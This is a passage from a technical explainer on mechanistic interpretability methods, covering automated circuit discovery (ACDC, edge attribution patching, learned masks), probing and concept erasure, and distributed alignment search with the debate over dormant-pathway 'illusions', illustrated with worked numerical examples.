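The circuit ACDC finds also depends on the order in which it tests edges. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, ACDC removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer built to compute "A or B", where ACDC kept only one of the two inputs. On the task of continuing a repeated sequence, they got better circuits by testing each layer's heads in increasing order of index number, although these numbers are arbitrary labels.

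ACDC can use the logit difference instead of KL divergence, but then removing a component that lowers the logit difference counts as an improvement. During one search on IOI, the logit difference of the reduced network ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the hand-traced circuit. KL divergence avoids this problem, but even with it, ACDC recovered the negative name movers, which lower the logit difference, only at very small thresholds.

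### Scoring every edge from gradients

ACDC takes one run per edge and prompt, or about 3.2 million runs for 100 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, replaces these runs with the gradient estimate described earlier. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge as

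score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇ᵥm

where ∇ᵥm is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the *input* of v. Suppose the counterfactual prompt changes u's output by (2, −1). If the gradient at the input of v is (−0.1, 0.05), the edge from u to v scores −0.25. If the gradient at the input of another component w is (0.1, 0.2), the edge from u to w scores 0. The change in u is the same for all of u's edges, and the gradient at v is the same for all edges into v, so scoring edges takes no more passes than scoring components. The researcher keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

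EAP's scores can be poor estimates of individual edges' effects. In the Python task, the edges' exact effects explained only 27% of the variance in the scores, and Syed and colleagues conclude that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. EAP still matched the hand-traced circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Inaccurate scores can still select the right edges because the important ones only need to score higher than the rest. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone.

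EAP can't use KL divergence as its measure, because the divergence is at its minimum in the unaltered run and every gradient there is zero. Hanna and colleagues solve this by averaging the gradient over K blends of the two prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/K) Σₖ ∇ᵥm, with the gradient taken at input x′ + (k/K)(x − x′), for k = 1 to K

Here x and x′ are the prompts' token vectors, because words themselves can't be blended. The method is called EAP-IG, after integrated gradients, and K = 5 was found to be enough. Because all the edges change together, the score again doesn't measure the effect of changing one edge alone.

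Hanna and colleagues also build the circuit backwards from the output, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that feeds the circuit so far, because taking the k highest-scoring edges can select some that have no path to the output within the circuit. They compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching of single edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small, aiming for circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges and at least 85% faithfulness.

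On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it selected received no input from within the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues removed such dead ends, the circuits with 100 and 200 edges were empty. The other methods avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the token vectors to the first MLP.

Exact patching didn't always give the best circuit. On IOI, its circuits quickly passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from EAP and EAP-IG with the logit difference stayed near 0.6. But when the model had to name the category of an object, EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, and exact patching did not. More accurate edge scores therefore don't guarantee a good circuit. Even exact scores measure the effect of one change at a time, while testing a circuit changes nearly all the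 edges at once.

### Adding token positions

The methods described so far treat an edge as in the circuit at every token position or at none. If an edge scores +5 at the subject and −5 at the verb, its total is zero and the search drops it. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 20 positions totals 10 and outranks one that scores 8 at a single position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on IOI in GPT-2 small. When they stopped scores at different positions from cancelling, 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% were replaced, compared with 3.9% when they only changed the sample of prompts. When they used each edge's largest score instead of its sum, 17.5% were replaced, compared with 3.6% when they only changed the sample.

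Their method scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges that connect positions through attention. To score these added edges, it recomputes a head's output exactly with the counterfactual query, key or value from one position, and uses the gradient only for what happens after the head, much as AtP\* does. On the year-span task, the circuits reached similar faithfulness with far fewer edges.

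Positions are easy to compare across prompts that share a template. For varied text, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, with both "war" and "Black Plague" labelled "subject", for example, and add up the scores within each span. A language model can propose and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human labels. But the labels determine which positions the search can distinguish, so the search can miss part of a mechanism if they are poorly chosen.

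*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the method to larger models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, that grade other models' answers. The study also scored edges with a second attribution rule. On average, 42% of the edges in either rule's top 200 were in both. This overlap is far above chance (99% of random comparisons gave at most 5.8%), but many edges still depend on the choice of rule.

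### Learning which parts to keep

Instead of scoring each part, a researcher can train a mask, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of each part's original value to keep. A mask value of 0.3 mixes 30% of the original value with 70% of the replacement. The network's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent changes only the mask to minimise

E[ D(M(x), M(x; mask)) ] + λ × expected number of parts with a mask value above 0

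The first term is the average distance D, often KL divergence, between the full network's output and the masked network's. The second penalizes the circuit's size, and λ sets how much faithfulness the researcher will give up for a smaller one.

A mask value of 0.5 leaves it unclear whether a part belongs to the circuit, so training has to push the values to 0 or 1. A common technique, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018, draws each value at random from a distribution that training can shift up or down. It stretches the draw from the range 0 to 1 to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, a draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04, which is then set to 0. Training therefore includes cases where parts are fully removed or fully intact, but the calculation still has usable gradients. After training, the researcher rounds every value to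 0 or 1 and should measure faithfulness again, because rounding can change the output.

Training the values together lets the mask respond to interactions, as the OR circuit shows. Let a and b be the mask values of its two inputs, and let the output be a + b − ab. If the first term is the shortfall from 1, the objective is

(1 − a)(1 − b) + λ(a + b)

The loss is 2λ if the mask keeps both inputs, λ if it keeps one and 1 if it keeps neither, so for a small λ the best mask keeps one. Training starts with both at 1, where neither seems to matter, so the penalty lowers both. But as b falls, the slope for a becomes steeper, and a small random difference determines which of the two survives. The mask thus avoids dropping both redundant routes, but it keeps only one of them. Conmy and colleagues saw this in their OR transformer, where a learned mask also kept just one of the two inputs, along with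 several irrelevant parts.

For an AND circuit, the objective is 1 − ab + λ(a + b). If a and b start at 1, training keeps both inputs when λ is small. If they start at 0, it would keep neither, because raising either one alone only increases the penalty.

The main variants differ in what they mask and what data they need:

- *Subnetwork probing* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) originally trained a mask over weights together with a small classifier that read linguistic information from the network. Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier, masked whole components and used counterfactual activations as replacements. The mask is short, but it can't separate two edges that leave the same component.
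- *Desiderata-based masking* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) trains the mask on statements of how the answer should change when the selected components take counterfactual values. It needs a target answer for every such pair of prompts. In LLaMA-13B, it narrowed the retrieval of a variable's value in arithmetic problems to nine of about 1,600 attention heads and one MLP.
- *Edge pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge its own mask value. It can train on as many as 100,000 examples, and in CodeLlama-13B it found circuits that matched the full model's performance with less than 0.04% of the edges.
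- *Uniform gradient sampling*, which Li and Janson introduced together with optimal ablation, sets some edges fully on or off at each step and gives others a random strength between 0 and 1. Averaged over these strengths, the gradient equals the difference between having the edge and not having it, given the current state of the other edges. With optimal ablation it needs no counterfactual prompts.

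Masks over edges take much more memory than masks over components. Normally, later layers read only the running sum in the residual stream. With edge masks, each receiving component reads its own mixture of all the earlier outputs, so those outputs must be stored separately. In Llama-3.1-70B, that means storing 5,201 vectors of 8,192 numbers at each position, or about 8.5 gigabytes for a 100-token prompt at two bytes per number. The stored counterfactual outputs take up the same amount again.

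*CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for finding and testing circuits, includes a method called IBCircuit that learns a mask from the original prompts alone. Most of the library's other methods, including ACDC and the EAP family, need matched pairs of prompts. By default, the library's version of IBCircuit makes 1,000 passes through the training data.

Each value of λ also gives only one circuit, so Conmy and colleagues used 32 values to trace how faithfulness varies with circuit size. A single list of edge scores gives a circuit of any size. Training a mask may also create a behaviour the network doesn't have. To test this, they shuffled the weights of a trained model until it could no longer continue repeated sequences, then searched the shuffled model for a circuit that would imitate the original. Masks that replaced activations with zeros brought the shuffled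 model's outputs closer to the original's, and masks that used counterfactual activations did so to some extent. Researchers can run the same control on any learned mask.

### Why the best group is hard to find

Finding the best circuit is hard because edges interact. If their effects simply added up, the best circuit of 100 edges would be the 100 edges with the largest effects, and the number of possible subsets of edges, about 6 × 10⁹⁷⁸⁰ in GPT-2 small, would not be an obstacle.

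Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example. A network with inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, has six components whose outputs it combines with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | x₂ |
| 2 and 3 | x₁ each |
| 4 and 5 | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| 6 | 0 |

Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂. Component 1 alone would give the same output. But a search that removes one component at a time can remove only component 6, because removing 2, 3, 4 or 5 leaves its partner uncancelled. The search therefore stops with five components, whatever order it tries them in.

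Hadad and colleagues use such cases to separate four meanings of "minimal". A circuit is *quasi-minimal* if at least one of its parts is essential, and *locally minimal* if every part is. It is *subset-minimal* if no part or group of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful, and *cardinally minimal* if no faithful circuit is smaller. The five-component circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. Components 2 and 4 together form a subset-minimal circuit, and component 1 alone is cardinally minimal.

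In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved that finding a smallest sufficient circuit in a multi-layer perceptron is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Many versions of the problem stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small, and many cannot be approximated efficiently. These results concern the worst case. Trained networks may be easier, but nobody has shown that they are, and a search that works on one network is not guaranteed to work on another.

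Weaker goals are much easier to reach. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, the researcher orders the edges and uses binary search to find a point where adding one edge makes an unfaithful circuit faithful. For 32,491 edges, this takes about 15 tests, but the resulting circuit may contain thousands of unnecessary edges. Guaranteeing local minimality by sweeping through the edges repeatedly can take up to about a billion tests.

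Selecting the parts with the highest scores ignores interactions between them. ACDC takes account of what it has already removed but never restores it, so an early mistake is permanent. Learned masks can change many parts together and bring a part back during training, but they can settle on a local optimum, and rounding the mask values may make the result worse. None of these practical methods measures how far its circuit is from the smallest one.

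Hadad and colleagues use a test of faithfulness that gives stronger guarantees. A circuit that passes on sample inputs may still fail on inputs between them, so they join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use a verification program to prove that their outputs stay within a set distance over a whole continuous region of inputs. A second check covers all the replacement values that a region of inputs can produce. Under suitable conditions, adding parts to a circuit that passes both checks never makes it fail, so a single pass that tries removing each part in turn yields a subset-minimal circuit. One condition is that the network must be able to produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. This is demanding, since Grant and colleagues showed that such mixtures can fall outside the natural range.

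They also derive a lower limit on circuit size. If ablating some small group of parts always destroys faithfulness, every faithful circuit must include at least one part from that group. The smallest set that includes a part from each known such group therefore can't be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. If that set is faithful, it is the smallest faithful circuit.

The method is slow even for small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a search that checked only sample inputs took 0.23 seconds and found circuits with an average of 16.5 filters, but only 46.5% of these circuits were faithful throughout the tested region. The version with proofs took about 50 minutes, and all its circuits were faithful throughout the region. They were only slightly larger, with an average of 19.2 filters. Current verification programs can't handle large language models, so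 the method is not yet an alternative to ACDC or learned masks for those models.

### Training a network to have small circuits

Search is also hard because ordinary networks connect almost everything to everything. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. An edge in these models is a single non-zero weight between two neurons or similar units, which is much finer than an edge between two attention heads.

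For each of several simple tasks, they then trained a mask that removes as many units as possible while keeping the error on the task below a fixed level, with removed units set to their mean. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they got by pruning ordinary models with a similar error on general text in the same way. One task is to close quoted text with the same mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron in the first layer responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end, where it determines the closing mark.

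Neurons in sparse models can serve as mediators, which the polysemantic neurons of ordinary models rarely can. But sparse models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size. Making sparse models larger improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, though Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The circuits also explain only the specially trained model, not one already in use. To address this, Gao and colleagues trained connections that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one, and they describe the results as preliminary.

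## Learning a subspace that carries a hypothesised variable

A researcher can't list every direction, so finding a good one takes optimisation, which means adjusting a candidate step by step to improve a score. The score needs supervision, either from a label for each prompt, such as "singular" or "plural", or from an algorithm that the researcher suspects the network follows. Labels are easier to get, but they lead to directions that contain information about a variable, whether or not the network uses those directions.

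### Probing and erasure

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict a property of the input. To look for grammatical number, the researcher runs the network on a few thousand labelled sentences, stores the activation h at the noun in one layer, and fits

p(plural) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The learned weights w are a direction in activation space. This takes one run per sentence and no counterfactual prompts.

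An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an example in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification, the model tracks whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The activations along one direction in an MLP's hidden layer separate the two orders well, so a probe could use that direction. But the layer affects the rest of the network only through a matrix that maps its 3,072 values to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers. The direction lies entirely within those dimensions, and swapping the activations along it left the logit difference unchanged.

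A researcher therefore has to intervene on the direction, for example by patching it, which moves h along w until w · h equals its value on a counterfactual prompt. A patch can fail even when the network uses the concept, because the best direction for decoding can differ from the one the network uses. Suppose the first neuron holds the concept plus some noise and the second holds the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so w = (1, −1). If later layers read only the first neuron, a patch along w changes that neuron's activation by half as much as it should.

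The other option is to erase the information and check whether behaviour suffers. Erasing the probe's direction often leaves some of the information behind. For example, if the average activation is (2, 1) for singular nouns and (0, 0) for plural ones, erasing the first coordinate still leaves a difference in the second. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, the researcher therefore trains a probe, erases its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats guessing. The researcher then compares the damage to behaviour with the damage from erasing the same number of random directions. Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe could decode a property did not predict how much the model relied on it.

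LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, replaces the repeated training with a formula. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation, so LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. Both methods also remove whatever else is linearly correlated with the label. If plural nouns in the dataset mostly name animals, erasing grammatical number also removes some information about animals, so any damage to the model's behaviour can't be attributed to the loss of number alone.

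### From an algorithm to a trained rotation

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction from the effects of interventions instead of from labels. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) base DAS on the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls such a search "what-then-where" because the researcher first proposes the algorithm and then looks for its variables in the network.

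Suppose a model can add two-digit numbers, and a researcher suspects that it carries the one as people do on paper. DAS would test this as follows:

1. State the algorithm. Let T be the sum of the tens digits and U the last digit of the sum of the ones digits. The carry C is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The answer is 10 × (T + C) + U.
2. Pick a variable, here C, and a place to look for it, such as the residual stream at the last token after a middle layer.
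3. Choose two prompts. The original, which papers on DAS call the *base*, is 17 + 25, with T = 3, C = 1 and U = 2. The counterfactual is 30 + 47, with C = 0.
4. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base with the carry from the counterfactual. This is 10 × (3 + 0) + 2 = 32.
5. Run the network on both prompts and multiply each stored activation by a rotation matrix R, which expresses it in new coordinates.
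6. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the counterfactual. Rotate the result back and let the rest of the network run.
7. Compare the network's output with 32 and adjust R by gradient descent to make 32 more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher repeats steps 3 to 7 over many pairs of prompts. With h for the base activation and h′ for the counterfactual one, steps 5 and 6 amount to

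h_new = Rᵀ [ (1 − M) ∘ Rh + M ∘ Rh′ ]

where M has a 1 for each coordinate to swap and a 0 for the rest, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. In the earlier example with (5, 5) on "The key" and (−2, 4) on "The keys", the right rotation turns these vectors into (7, −1) and (2, 4). Swapping the first coordinate gives (2, −1), and rotating back gives (2, 1), the activation that changes grammatical number and nothing else. That example assumed the weights 0.6 and 0.8, whereas DAS has to learn them.

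Neither prompt has 32 as its answer, so the network can't produce it by copying either answer. Other pairs of prompts rule out variables related to the carry. The table lists what the network would output if the swapped coordinates held the carry, the whole sum of the ones digits, or the tens digit of the answer.

| Base | Counterfactual | Carry | Sum of ones digits | Tens digit of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
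| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 37 | 72 |
| 30 + 47 = 77 | 17 + 25 = 42 | 87 | 82 | 47 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 38 + 26 = 64 | 42 | 44 | 62 |

In the last row, both sums carry a one, so the swap should change nothing. Without such pairs, training could produce a subspace that encodes other information besides the carry.

Swapping a variable's value between inputs, in the network or in the algorithm, is an *interchange intervention*. To score the finished rotation, the researcher computes the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

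IIA = (number of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's) / (number of pairs)

A score of 1 over every possible pair would mean that the algorithm and the network respond identically to these swaps. Two two-digit numbers make 8,100 possible addition problems, and these form about 66 million ordered pairs, so researchers usually estimate the IIA from a sample.

A swap that has no effect would still have an IIA of about 50% in a model that adds correctly. With random digits, two sums have the same carry about half the time, and in those cases the correct prediction is the base's ordinary answer. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with this kind of baseline, or test only pairs in which the variable changes.

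### What rotation found that neurons did not

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how a search over whole neurons can reject a correct hypothesis. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds these together and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first hidden value stood for p, copying 0.60 from the second run into the first would change the output to "true". But the sum becomes 1.54, so the output stays "false". If the hidden values are first rotated back by 20 degrees, each coordinate equals one of the inputs, and every swap gives the output that the hypothesis predicts.

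They then applied DAS to a small trained network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two have the same relation (equal or unequal) as the last two. The hypothesised algorithm computes each equality separately, then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00. The best match between the two equality variables and blocks of whole neurons reached 0.60, and rounding the learned rotation to the nearest assignment of whole neurons gave 0.73. These scores are from the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs.

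A perfect IIA does not establish what a subspace contains. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". But when they trained a second rotation within this subspace, it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The subspace stored the two words, and the network had not yet computed how they were related at that point. When they ran the same test on the equality network, they could not recover the first object's identity from the subspace for the first equality, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

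### Learning the size and the place

DAS finds the rotation, but the researcher still has to choose the layer, the token position and the number of coordinates to swap. With 1,024 coordinates, trying every subspace size would take 1,024 separate searches. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) avoids these searches with Boundless DAS, which gives each variable a block of rotated coordinates and learns where the block begins and ends. The entries of M near the block's boundaries start as fractions so that gradient descent can move the boundaries, and these entries approach 0 or 1 during training.

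Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a task that required it to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two given prices. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, searching seven layers at every position from the first digit of the amount onwards.

| Hypothesised variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
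|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The mid-point between the two prices | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The pair of prices itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The comparison supports the first two algorithms, although each score is the highest over many places and the best of three runs, which biases the scores upward. The checks on new prompts are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues trained one rotation on prices between 5.49 and 8.49 dollars and tested it on prices between 2.51 and 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.94 for the first range and 0.95 for the second. Adding irrelevant text before the instruction, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", lowered the highest IIA only from 0.86 to 0.83. Where the search succeeded, each variable needed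 roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096 dimensions (5–10%). This is a lot for a variable with two values, so the subspace may well contain other information.

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of position. It trains a second transformer that receives a description of a concept, such as "the country of a city", and can read the activations of the model under study on both prompts. Given "Vienna is in" and "I love Paris", the second transformer selects the last token of "Vienna" and the token "Paris" for the swap. It then reflects a learned set of directions to get a subspace for the concept. If the swap works, the model under study completes "Vienna is in" with "France". The researcher still chooses the layer.

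Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on Llama 3 8B with RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates and three other types of entity. A method has to change one attribute of an entity, such as a laureate's birth year, without changing others, such as the field of study. The score averages how often the method changes the target attribute and how often it leaves another attribute unchanged. HyperDAS set a new best score with a single model for all five types of entity, and training a separate model for each type raised the score further.

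This flexibility makes the result harder to interpret. Ordinary DAS uses the same rotation for every prompt, whereas HyperDAS can use a different subspace for each pair of prompts. It might also detect that the base prompt doesn't ask about the described concept and leave the activations unchanged. Sun and colleagues mask the base prompt to block trivial solutions, and they acknowledge the wider concern that a powerful method can inject new information into a model instead of finding what is there.

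### Subspaces that activate a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues object that swapping the value of a learned subspace can change the output as predicted even if the network never uses that subspace on ordinary prompts. Suppose one neuron is 1 on singular prompts and −1 on plural ones, but has no effect on later layers. A second neuron would change the answer if it became negative, but it is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The singular activation is (1, 0) and the plural one is (−1, 0). The table shows the results of several swaps from plural to singular.

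| What the researcher swaps | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (−1, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | None |
| The direction halfway between them, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | Changes to plural |

To swap along the diagonal, the researcher replaces the projection of (1, 0) onto it, 0.71, with that of (−1, 0), which is −0.71. This moves the activation by −1.41 along the diagonal, which subtracts 1 from both neurons and gives (0, −1). The first neuron differs between the prompts and the second influences the output, so the diagonal appears to carry grammatical number although neither neuron mediates it. The activation (0, −1) never occurs without intervention, so this is a harmful departure of the kind that Grant and colleagues describe. The DAS objective measures only whether the output is right, so it does not prevent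 training from finding the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small. They swapped the order of the names in the opening clause of IOI prompts, from "Mary and John" to "John and Mary". If John does the giving, the answer is "Mary" in both prompts, but the model finds it partly by position. Swapping only the position signal should therefore make it answer "John". They trained one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP and another in the residual stream after the same layer, then tested both on new names and sentence templates. In the table, removing 100% of the logit difference leaves no average preference between the names, and removing more makes the model favour the wrong one.

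| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

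For the MLP, the ignored part of the direction lies in the dimensions that the output matrix discards. Removing it should make no difference if the direction carries a signal the network uses, but most of the effect disappeared. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues removed the part that the three main name movers can't use to compute where to attend, and most of the effect remained.

They expect such directions in almost any unused MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. The MLP's hidden values reflect the signal in the stream, and its output matrix can write in nearly any direction, so both halves of the diagonal are usually available. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, which suggests that finding such a direction is little evidence of what the MLP has learned.

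The same geometry may explain why Meng and colleagues' method for editing facts can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The method adds a simple correction to one MLP's output matrix. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, these edits were close to an intervention on a single direction. That intervention had almost no effect without the part of the direction that doesn't change the MLP's output. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the fact.

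### The reply and the tests that separate the cases

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and question the test. Natural activations vary in some directions that later layers ignore. A direction that captures this variation will normally include an ignored part, so finding such a part is not a sign of error.

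Wu and colleagues' counterexample is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. Its hidden values on input x are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third, so it returns x. Both groups agree that the third value carries the signal. Copying it from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. But Wu and colleagues calculate that the output reaches only 1.8 if they first remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, so the test seems to reject a correct answer.

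That calculation leaves the remaining vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as a swap along the line that this vector spans, which requires rescaling it to length one. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the correct direction passes, but so does the misleading diagonal between the first two values. The network has only one output, so removing the ignored part of any direction leaves the same line. The toy network is therefore too small for this test to distinguish the correct direction from the misleading one, and the example supports neither side.

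Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiments is more convincing. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers on a task that GPT-2 small gets right 91.6% of the time, and they would count this as finding nothing. A fall in the logit difference can also exaggerate success. If the probability of one name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that circuits often have several components with the same role, and that three components with an effect of this size would flip the answer. Both points are reasonable, but they lead to different thresholds for what counts as a mediator.

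In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that the algorithm is just "return the other prompt's answer", and that many directions could do this for a single pair. They suggest training a direction on many pairs and testing it on others. This would rule out directions that fit only one pair, but not all dormant pathways, because the MLP direction in the IOI experiment still had its effect on new names and templates.

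Other tests check for dormant pathways more directly. One is to swap the component's whole activation. The swapped-in values occur together naturally, so a dormant pathway stays dormant, as it did in the MLP. This test can be wrong if the component contains two active subspaces whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they consider it implausible that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Another useful test is to check which components write to the direction and which read it. The residual stream direction passed this test. Earlier heads known to send the position signal write to it, and its cosine similarity with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

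Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS on the residual stream, because no earlier component can send a signal past it at that position. Wu and colleagues also found the signal there, with an IIA of 70% for the residual stream after this layer, compared with 4% for the MLP's hidden layer. The attention block's combined output reached 48%, but each of the layer's attention heads had an IIA of zero on its own, so a search restricted to one head at a time would have missed the signal.

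### The data the search needs and what its failure means

A probe needs a label for each prompt, whereas DAS needs an algorithm precise enough to give an output for every swap. But once the researcher has written that algorithm, a program can generate and label any number of pairs. The model also has to do the task well. Wu and colleagues kept the two prices in the Alpaca task $2.50 to $7.50 apart because the model made too many errors outside that range. A full rotation of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million entries to train, so testing on pairs not used in training is essential.

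A large space also gives the search more opportunity to find something by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. The IIA didn't improve in small networks, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. Wu and colleagues repeated this control with an untrained 7-billion-parameter model and reached an IIA of up to 69%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 66%. The IIA fell to zero on all their checks with new prompts, so a researcher who reports only the training score can't rule out a chance result.

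The network may still follow the algorithm even if the search fails. Training may have stopped at a local optimum, or the variable may be in another layer, spread over several positions, or stored in a non-linear form that no rotation can isolate. The model's errors also limit interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) when the algorithm always gives the right answer. Even so, Wu and colleagues found an IIA of 0.71 on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca got wrong, which suggests that Alpaca used much the same mechanism on them.

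The low score for the pair of prices is an example. Alpaca needs both prices to answer, so it must represent them somewhere. But the search covered only positions after the prices, where later layers may already have reduced them to the two comparisons. The result is evidence against a linear copy of the pair in a single vector at those positions, but not against the model using the prices. A failure is more informative when a rival hypothesis succeeds in the same place with the same amount of data and subspace size, because poor optimisation or too little data is then a less likely explanation.

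## Searching for features that are not linear

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable in a linear subspace, but networks store some variables in other forms. Replacing the rotation that DAS learns with a more flexible map can find these, but a flexible enough map will also find variables the network doesn't use.

### Days on a circle and positions stored by magnitude

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for concepts that need several dimensions and don't split into simpler parts. It found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, and do the same for the months of the year.

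Suppose a network represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Copying only Tuesday's first coordinate into Monday gives (0.62, 0), which is still closest to Monday and equally far from Tuesday and Sunday. Copying both coordinates gives Tuesday exactly. DAS can therefore swap the day by swapping a plane instead of a single direction, so a circle doesn't by itself require a non-linear search.

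Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days and months, for example to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) lists this among several studies in which intervening on curved representations systematically changed a model's behaviour. It also cites reports that models place numbers on a helix. The shape alone is weaker evidence that a model uses it, because another study the paper cites (Feucht and others, 2026) found that a model can store a cyclic concept in a circle without computing with it.

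Gupta and colleagues tested whether the points between two days of the week represent anything in the network. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations for each day over many sentences and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. When they moved an activation along this curve at constant speed in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output.

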